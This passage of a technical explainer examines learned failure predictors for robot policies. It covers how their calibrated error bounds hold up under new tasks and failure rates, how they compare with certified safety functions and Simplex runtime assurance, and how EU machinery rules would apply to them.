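The top row resembles the occluded drone setting. If the same drone moves to an easier place, where it crashes in 5% of flights, three out of four alarms are false.

The misclassification error rises only slightly, from 12.5% in the top row to 14.8% in the bottom row. Both values are below the 15.4% bound for the occluded setting, so checking them against the bound would reveal no problem. But in the easier setting, a predictor that never raises an alarm would have an error of only 5%.

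In harder surroundings, by contrast, alarms become more trustworthy. The predictor still misses one failure in ten, but the number of missed failures grows from 10 to 102 because there are more failures.

Failure rates can vary this much within a single benchmark. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested the VLA OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks with seven types of change to the scene, the instruction or the robot. The policy failed in 27.5% of rollouts with a new object layout and in 77.5% with a new camera position. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another robustness benchmark, the VLA GR00T-N1.7's score fell from 57.0 to 41.5 and then 20.5 over three levels of occlusion, but stayed at about 63 over all levels of shadow.

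In practice, the FPR and FNR will rarely stay constant either. The table shows the loss from the failure rate alone, and any change in the predictor's scores adds to that loss.

### Calibrated thresholds on unseen tasks

Podolinsky and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how calibrated error rates change on unseen tasks. They set the threshold of their predictor, VLA-TuG, on familiar LIBERO-X tasks, then applied it to tasks used in neither training nor calibration. On the familiar tasks, the Learn-then-Test targets for false alarms and early detection held in every certified run. The guarantee does not cover the unseen tasks, but the table shows how often the targets still held there.

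| False alarm and early detection targets | Certified runs | False alarm target held | Early detection target held | Average FPR, familiar tasks | Average FPR, unseen tasks | Average early detection, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 15% | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.3% | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| 20% and 35% | 7 | 5 | 4 | 10.4% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| 25% and 35% | 8 | 6 | 6 | 12.4% | 22.7% | 49.2% |
| 30% and 45% | 7 | 6 | 4 | 15.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
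| 40% and 55% | 10 | 6 | 8 | 24.1% | 43.3% | 66.6% |
| 50% and 65% | 10 | 4 | 9 | 31.1% | 59.2% | 77.6% |

The false alarm target held in 40% to 86% of the certified runs, and the early detection target held in 57% to 90%. An operator needs both to hold on the same robot, which can't have happened more often than either did alone. For example, with targets of 20% and 35%, one held in five of the seven runs and the other in four, so both held in at least two runs and at most four.

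These shares come from so few runs that a single run changes a share by 10 to 14 percentage points. The three runs with held-out tasks shared one set of unseen tasks, and the three with held-out combinations shared another, so the 14 runs cover only ten different sets. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the shares as trends rather than precise rates.

They also compare the method with simple conformal thresholds, which met false alarm targets from 15% to 50% in at most 3 of 14 runs on unseen tasks. According to the paper's summary, the bounds remain valid in up to 86% of runs, "versus at most 21% for baselines". The detailed results are less one-sided, since the time-varying conformal threshold met the 15% target in 29% of runs. The two conformal methods met a 10% target in 50% and 36% of runs, while Learn-then-Test certified no run.

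Learn-then-Test seems to hold up better on unseen tasks mainly because it starts with a larger safety margin. Its average FPR on familiar tasks was 5.3% against a 15% target, so it could nearly double and stay below the target. The simple conformal threshold's FPR also nearly doubled, from 14.2% to 25.8%.

Learn-then-Test with a 20% false alarm target performed much like the simple conformal threshold with a 10% target. Their FPRs were 10.4% and 9.3% on familiar tasks and 15.5% and 15.6% on unseen tasks, where their early detection was also similar (37.0% and 35.3%). The averages cover different sets of runs, but they suggest that an operator who expects new tasks could get similar protection from a simple threshold by setting its target well below the acceptable false alarm rate, though neither method provides a way to determine how far below is enough.

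On unseen tasks, the guaranteed share of correct alarms was met more often than the targets it is calculated from. Every certified run met it at false alarm targets up to 30%, as did 8 of 10 runs at 40% and 7 of 10 at 50%. Podolinsky and colleagues attribute the misses mostly to failure rates that differ between the calibration tasks and the unseen ones. When they recomputed the guarantee with the unseen tasks' own failure rate, it held in all 10 runs at the 40% target, but in only 6 of 10 at the 50% target. Using the correct failure rate was not enough at 50% because 6 of the 10 runs had missed the false alarm target itself.

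### Do the scores follow novelty or failure?

A predictor is more likely to work in new surroundings if its score rises when the policy is about to fail but stays low when the surroundings are merely unfamiliar. Römer and colleagues tested this by dividing rollouts into four groups, according to whether the surroundings were familiar and whether the policy succeeded. A score that measures failure should be higher for failures in familiar surroundings than for successes in unfamiliar ones. If the score measured only novelty, the order would be reversed.

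Averaged over their five tasks, both scores in their predictor FIPER passed this test. The novelty score and the entropy of the proposed actions were clearly higher for failures in familiar surroundings. The gap was larger for the novelty score than for two competing observation-based scores, and larger for entropy than for two competing action-based scores. However, the action-based scores generally separated failures from successes less well than the observation-based ones.

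A single score above the threshold triggers an alarm, so a predictor can raise many false alarms even when its average scores separate successes from failures. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, the detector that compares images with clusters from successful runs had this problem and raised false alarms in most successful rollouts.

### Training on altered scenes

Engineers can also add some of the expected changes to the training and calibration data. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) did this for the MLP version of *SAFE*, the detector that reads a VLA's activations. It used contrast sets, which are versions of a scene or instruction with a small change that leaves the task the same. In simulation, it added objects that were irrelevant to the task and did not block the robot's normal path, or had a chatbot rephrase the instruction. On a real arm, it also used cluttered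 backgrounds, new objects and different arrangements. It reran the VLA under each changed condition and recorded whether it succeeded, since a changed scene can change the robot's actions and the outcome.

The resulting system, SAFECAST, uses these rollouts both to train the detector and to set its threshold. The real-world tests contained stronger changes than the contrast sets, including new tasks, different lighting and altered starting positions of the robot. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of failures caught):

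F1 = 2 · precision · recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Policy | Always raise an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π₀, real arm | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π₀-FAST, real arm | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every row, most clearly on the real arm with π₀. But in that row, a predictor that always raises an alarm has a far better F1 score than either. This is partly because F1 doesn't count successful rollouts that correctly raise no alarm, so constant alarms score well when the policy often fails, as it did in about 58% of these rollouts. The SAFE and SAFECAST scores are also averages over nine thresholds, and the strictest ones catch few failures, which lowers the average. Even so, the π₀ result gives an operator little reason to rely on SAFECAST under such strong changes.

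Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, which rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on the real arm with π₀. They calculate it from the same nine thresholds, and a predictor that always raises an alarm scores 0 on it. The usual value of 0.5 for guessing probably doesn't apply, then, and these numbers are not comparable with ROC-AUC values from other studies.

Adding altered scenes to the calibration set doesn't restore the guarantee for arbitrary new surroundings. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that they do not assume the original and altered rollouts to be exchangeable. If an operator calibrates on a random mix of both, the conformal bound applies to new rollouts from the same mix, but only to the mix as a whole. If half the successful rollouts come from each type of scene, a false alarm rate of 10% could mean 2% in the original scenes and 18% in the altered ones, so a robot that works only in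 altered scenes would exceed the target.

Zhu and colleagues also give the predictor information about what has changed. Before the robot moves, one classifier uses the VLA's encoding of the first image and the instruction to detect unfamiliar conditions. Another identifies the type of change, such as camera, lighting or layout. If the conditions are unfamiliar, a logistic regression model estimates the risk of failure after every action, using the type of change, 14 measures of the robot's movements and a summary of the VLA's activations so far.

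On 1,400 rollouts with changed conditions, of which 649 failed, the predictor's ROC-AUC was 0.69 after 10 actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60. Predicting from the type of change alone gave 0.67 after 60 actions, so most of the improvement comes from watching the robot.

After 60 actions, the current score was above the threshold in 70.7% of failures and 12.5% of successes. But by then the score had crossed the threshold at least once in 83.5% of failures and 50.7% of successes, so a robot that stops at its first alarm would have interrupted about half of the successful rollouts.

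The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the failure rate. If both percentages were the same for every type of change, 85% of alarms would be correct with a moved camera, but only 38% with a changed layout.

The 0.85 is also evidence only about familiar kinds of change on a new task. Zhu and colleagues held out one task at a time, but the training data contained all seven types of change. As with the drone in the occluded setting, the conditions were hard for the policy, but the predictor had trained on examples of them. Testing a new kind of change would require holding out, for example, every rollout with a moved camera.

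The first classifier adds another way to miss a failure. It failed to recognise 216 of the 1,400 rollouts as unfamiliar, so in normal operation the predictor would never have calculated a risk for them. Of these 216, 45 ended in failure. The classifier detected every moved camera but only 61% of the changed layouts. It also runs only once, so it can't detect a change that occurs after the robot has started.

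Some failures also show no early signs. In one rollout with a changed background, the robot made small, unremarkable movements up to action 60, when the predicted risk was 42%. It then barely moved for more than a hundred actions and ran out of time.

### Testing whether a bound still holds

An operator who can't rule out a new source of environments can check for its effects on the policy's performance. Farid, Veer and Majumdar's method, task-driven out-of-distribution detection, starts from a guaranteed limit on how badly the policy performs in environments from the training source. If the policy performs much worse than this limit over a series of new trials, the source has probably changed, because chance is an unlikely explanation. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this method from their own classifier, which uses the input rather than the policy's performance.

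Suppose a policy has a guaranteed failure rate of at most 25%, and it crashes in 6 of 10 new flights. If the guarantee still held, the chance of 6 or more crashes would be at most 2%, so the operator has good reason to think it no longer holds. For 5 or more crashes, the chance would be at most 8%, which most people would not consider enough evidence.

If the walls have a different colour but the drone flies as well as before, the test correctly raises no alarm, while a detector that compares images might raise one at every step.

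However, a short series of flights often misses a real change. If the failure rate has doubled from 25% to 50%, 10 flights produce the 6 or more crashes needed to reject the guarantee at the 5% level in only 38% of cases. With 30 flights, the threshold is 13 crashes and the test detects the doubling in 82% of cases, but the drone crashes an average of 15 times.

The same calculation can test a failure predictor's own bound. In the standard drone setting, the bound is a misclassification error of at most 12.8%. If it still held, 5 or more errors would occur in only about 3% of 15-flight series, so 5 errors in 15 flights would be good evidence that it no longer holds. To count the errors, though, the operator needs the true label of every stopped flight.

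Checking only the policy takes less effort but can miss that most alarms are false. In the hypothetical building with empty space behind its obstacles, the crash rate falls from 52% to 10%, so a test of the policy's performance shows no problem, even though nine out of ten alarms are false.

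## How does a learned alarm compare with a certified safety function?

Some factory machines stop automatically when someone is in danger. For example, a press stops when a worker reaches through its light curtain, a row of light beams in front of it. Safety engineers call this automatic stop a safety function. They ask for a stated limit on how often it may fail, a defined safe state (such as motors off and brakes on), and evidence for both.

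Like a certified safety function, a learned failure predictor triggers a stop, but its published guarantees cover less. The safe state for Farid and colleagues' drone is standing on the floor. Their guarantee limits the predictor's errors, but it does not cover a frozen camera, a crashed computer or a failed landing.

### How rarely a certified function may fail

Two international standards set the usual limits on failures of safety functions. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and has four safety integrity levels (SIL). ISO 13849-1 covers machine control systems and has five performance levels (PL). If a function has to act at most once a year, IEC 61508 limits the probability that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often, IEC 61508 limits its dangerous failures per hour, which is the measure ISO 13849-1 always uses.

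| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 61508 | Probability of failing when needed, same SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | PL a | – | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b | SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | – | SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

A function at the upper limit of PL d fails dangerously once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years of continuous operation. To show this, engineers take the known failure rates of relays, valves and sensors, allow for backup channels and self-tests, and add up the rates for the whole chain from sensor to brake. Programming mistakes have no known failure rate, so for design errors the standards prescribe a development process with reviews, tests and documentation.

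The predictors' published results do not meet SIL 1, the weakest on-demand band, which requires a function to miss fewer than 10% of the cases in which it is needed. The best real-world result for a single predictor, the occluded drone's, is compatible with missing up to 28% of failures. The highest early detection target that Podolinsky and colleagues certified was 65%, which leaves up to 35% of failures missed or caught too late. To show at 95% confidence that a predictor meets each level's limit, an operator would need 29 failures without a miss for SIL 1, 299 for SIL 2 and 2,995 for SIL 3.

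Learned alarms are further from meeting the per-hour limits. Suppose an arm makes one attempt a minute, the policy fails in 1% of attempts, and the predictor misses 10% of these failures. The predictor then misses 0.06 failures per hour, or one every 17 hours, which is 60,000 times the upper limit of PL d. With the same predictor, the arm would stay within the limit only if its policy failed no more than once in six million attempts.

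This comparison is rough, partly because most failed grasps don't hurt anyone. Even if only one missed failure in a thousand could injure someone, the rate of those failures would still be 60 times the limit.

The numbers also measure different kinds of error. The hourly limits cover random hardware failures, but a predictor can miss a crash even when all the hardware works. Its mistakes are more like design errors, for which the standards give no rate, and they tend to recur in the same situation.

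A second channel helps less when both channels can fail for the same reason. If two relays each fail to open once in a hundred times, and they fail independently, both will fail once in ten thousand times. But two predictors that receive the same camera images will both miss an obstacle that does not appear in the images.

### A proven monitor around an unproven controller

Runtime assurance lets a robot use a controller that nobody has verified, as long as engineers verify the parts that can overrule it. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

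- a complex controller, such as a learned policy, which does the task and needs no proof;
- a simple, verified controller, which might only brake to a halt;
- a verified monitor, which decides which controller is in charge.

The monitor uses a recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still prevent harm. At each check, it calculates whether the robot could leave this region before the next check. If so, the simple controller takes over at once.

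Suppose a drone flies at no more than 2 metres per second, brakes evenly to a stop in half a second, and measures the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.05 seconds. It covers up to 0.5 metres while braking and 0.1 metres between two measurements, so the monitor has to start braking when the nearest obstacle is 0.6 metres away. This argument holds however badly the policy steers, so engineers have to verify only the speed limit, the distance sensor, the comparison with 0.6 metres and the brakes.

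A learned predictor can't replace the monitor in this proof, because the proof needs a region that is certain to be safe and the predictor has an error rate. It can't replace the simple controller either, since it only outputs an alarm. But it can run alongside the policy on the unverified side, where it can stop the robot earlier and more gently than the monitor would, or react to failures that the monitor doesn't cover, such as an arm reaching for the wrong mug.

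The robot should then stop if either the monitor or the predictor triggers a stop, and the predictor must not be able to cancel or delay the monitor's stop. This way, a bad predictor can't weaken the verified protection, but it can still cause unnecessary stops.

The mug-grasping arm could use both a certified safety function and a learned alarm. A verified force sensor could stop the arm at the 20-newton limit regardless of the camera image. A learned predictor is better suited to detecting a failure to lift the mug, because that failure normally endangers nobody and has no simple recoverable region.

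Like a safety filter, the monitor can't protect the drone from obstacles that its sensors don't detect.

### From predictor errors to system failures

Whether the robot does harm depends on the backup action as well as on the predictor. With a predictor running, harm can come from a missed failure, from a correct alarm whose backup action fails, or from a false alarm whose backup action does damage. Adding these up gives

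P(system failure) = q · FNR + q · (1 − FNR) · b + (1 − q) · FPR · h

As before, q is the policy's failure rate. b is the chance that the backup action fails to prevent harm after a correct alarm, including when the alarm comes too late. h is the chance that the backup action itself does harm after a false alarm. The formula treats every missed failure as harmful.

If a policy fails in 20% of 1,000 rollouts and its failure predictor has an FNR and FPR of 10% each, the predictor misses 20 failures and raises 180 correct alarms and 80 false alarms. Its misclassification error is therefore 10%. The table varies only the backup action.

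| b | h | Missed failures | Failed backup actions | Harmful false alarms | System failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 (2.0%) |
| 10% | 5% | 20 | 18 | 4 | 42 (4.2%) |
| 50% | 5% | 20 | 90 | 4 | 114 (11.4%) |
| 100% | 50% | 20 | 180 | 40 | 240 (24.0%) |

Every row uses the same predictor, and a guarantee that its misclassification error is at most 10% would hold throughout. Yet in the third row the system fails in more than 10% of rollouts, and in the last row it fails more often than the policy without a predictor, which fails in 20%.

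Harm from false alarms matters more when the policy is more reliable. If the policy fails in 1% of rollouts, the same predictor raises 99 false alarms and 9 correct ones in 1,000 rollouts. With b at 10%, it prevents about 8 failures, so it does more harm than good once h exceeds about 8%. With the policy that fails in 20% of rollouts, the predictor would be worth using even if every false alarm did harm.

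A limit on the predictor's misclassification error, E, does become a limit on system failures if there is also a limit on b:

P(system failure) ≤ E + q · b

This holds because missed failures and false alarms together make up at most E of all rollouts, and correct alarms make up at most q.

For the occluded drone, E is 15.4% and q is 51.4%. The real flights included nine correct alarms. Even if all nine ended in a safe landing, b could be as high as 28%, which puts the limit for the whole system at about 30%. That is much better than the policy's 51.4%, but about twice the predictor's bound. Testing the braking and landing a few hundred more times would be the quickest way to lower the limit. These tests need no crashes, because an engineer can trigger the stop at a chosen distance from an imaginary obstacle.

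Kim and colleagues make the same point about robot manipulation in general. Improving safety in one layer, such as planning or monitoring, does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

### European rules for learned safety components

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It defines a safety component as a physical part or piece of software that

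- fulfils a safety function;
- reaches the market separately from the machine;
- endangers people if it fails;
- is not necessary for the machine to work.

A failure predictor would fit this definition if it were sold as an add-on to protect people, but not if it only saved time or kept objects such as mugs from breaking. The regulation also exempts machinery built for research and temporary use in laboratories.

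Annex I of the regulation lists higher-risk products, including safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers must have these products assessed by a third party, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the European Commission, confirm that a notified body must take part. This is an independent organisation authorised to check products under EU law. Annex I also covers systems of this kind built into a machine, but the stricter procedure then applies only to the built-in system.

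It is unclear whether "self-evolving" includes a predictor whose weights stay fixed after training. The term could cover only systems that keep learning in use, or any system whose behaviour comes from training data. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that, according to industry representatives, the meaning is not yet finally settled. In a *Joint industry position*, industry associations warn that such disagreements can significantly affect how companies design a machine's safety architecture.

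If the narrow reading prevails, a fixed predictor could still count as a "logic unit to ensure safety functions", a category in the second part of the list. Manufacturers can certify products in that part themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards (standards officially recognised under EU law) that cover all the relevant requirements. As of April 2026, the Commission had not published any decision recognising standards under the new regulation.

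Industry associations asked for the independent assessment of machine-learning components to be delayed until at least 24 months after the Commission's official guide settles the question. The European Trade Union Confederation strongly opposed this. A July 2026 amendment to the regulation did not include the delay.

Several of the regulation's technical requirements bear directly on failure predictors:

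- Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once it has received a stop command, so a predictor must not be able to overrule another safety function.
- A machine must not drop or eject an object it is holding, which rules out a backup action that simply cuts the power to a gripper if the gripper would then open.
- A machine must not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. Automatic recalibration that raises the alarm threshold could violate this.
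- The machine must allow a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years after each upload. A manufacturer that retrains a predictor with every new policy would have to log each version.
- If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, it must record data on the decisions of its safety software, and these data must remain available for a year.

The last requirement would preserve alarms and sensor readings, but after a stop the record would still lack the true label.

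The amendment of July 2026 also took machinery out of the direct scope of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, which cover matters such as data quality and human oversight. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery are available, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

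### The industrial robot standard

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots and the cells they work in, so it would apply to a factory version of the mug-grasping arm but not to the drone. The previous edition, from 2011, required PL d for safety functions unless a risk assessment justified another level. It also required that no single fault disable the function. The 2025 edition states the functional safety requirements more explicitly and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people.

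No published evidence on learned predictors comes close to showing that they meet the PL d limit. A manufacturer can still add a predictor to a robot if the robot's certified stops meet the standard without it.

### Extra protection or misplaced trust?

Farid and colleagues expect that adding a predictor could substantially improve a robot's safety. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* similarly argues for making policies more reliable through mechanisms outside the policies themselves.

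A hypothetical robot gets into ten dangerous situations a year, and its certified stop fails in one out of a thousand such situations, so it has an accident once in a hundred years on average. A predictor that prevents seven of the ten situations leaves three for the certified stop. If these three are no harder for the stop to handle than the others, accidents become 70% rarer, even though the predictor's false negative rate (FNR) of 30% would be far too high for a safety function.

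But if the company removes the certified stop because it trusts the predictor, there will be three accidents a year. A less obvious mistake is to keep the certified stop but let people work closer to the robot. If dangerous situations rise from ten to forty, twelve get past the predictor, and accidents become more frequent than before the company installed the predictor.

Critics of the 2026 amendment worry about misplaced trust in AI safety systems. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, describes a hypothetical forklift with AI-controlled emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system fails to recognise the person, and the driver has to brake at the last moment. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

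The piece calls the time until August 2028 a "two-year limbo" for machinery. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for other products to that date, so machinery's requirements will not apply later than theirs if the Commission meets its deadline. The Machinery Regulation's recording requirement partly addresses the complaint about missing records, at least for systems that count as self-evolving. However, the regulation requires these data only so that manufacturers can demonstrate conformity when a national authority asks, and it gives the forklift driver no right to see them.
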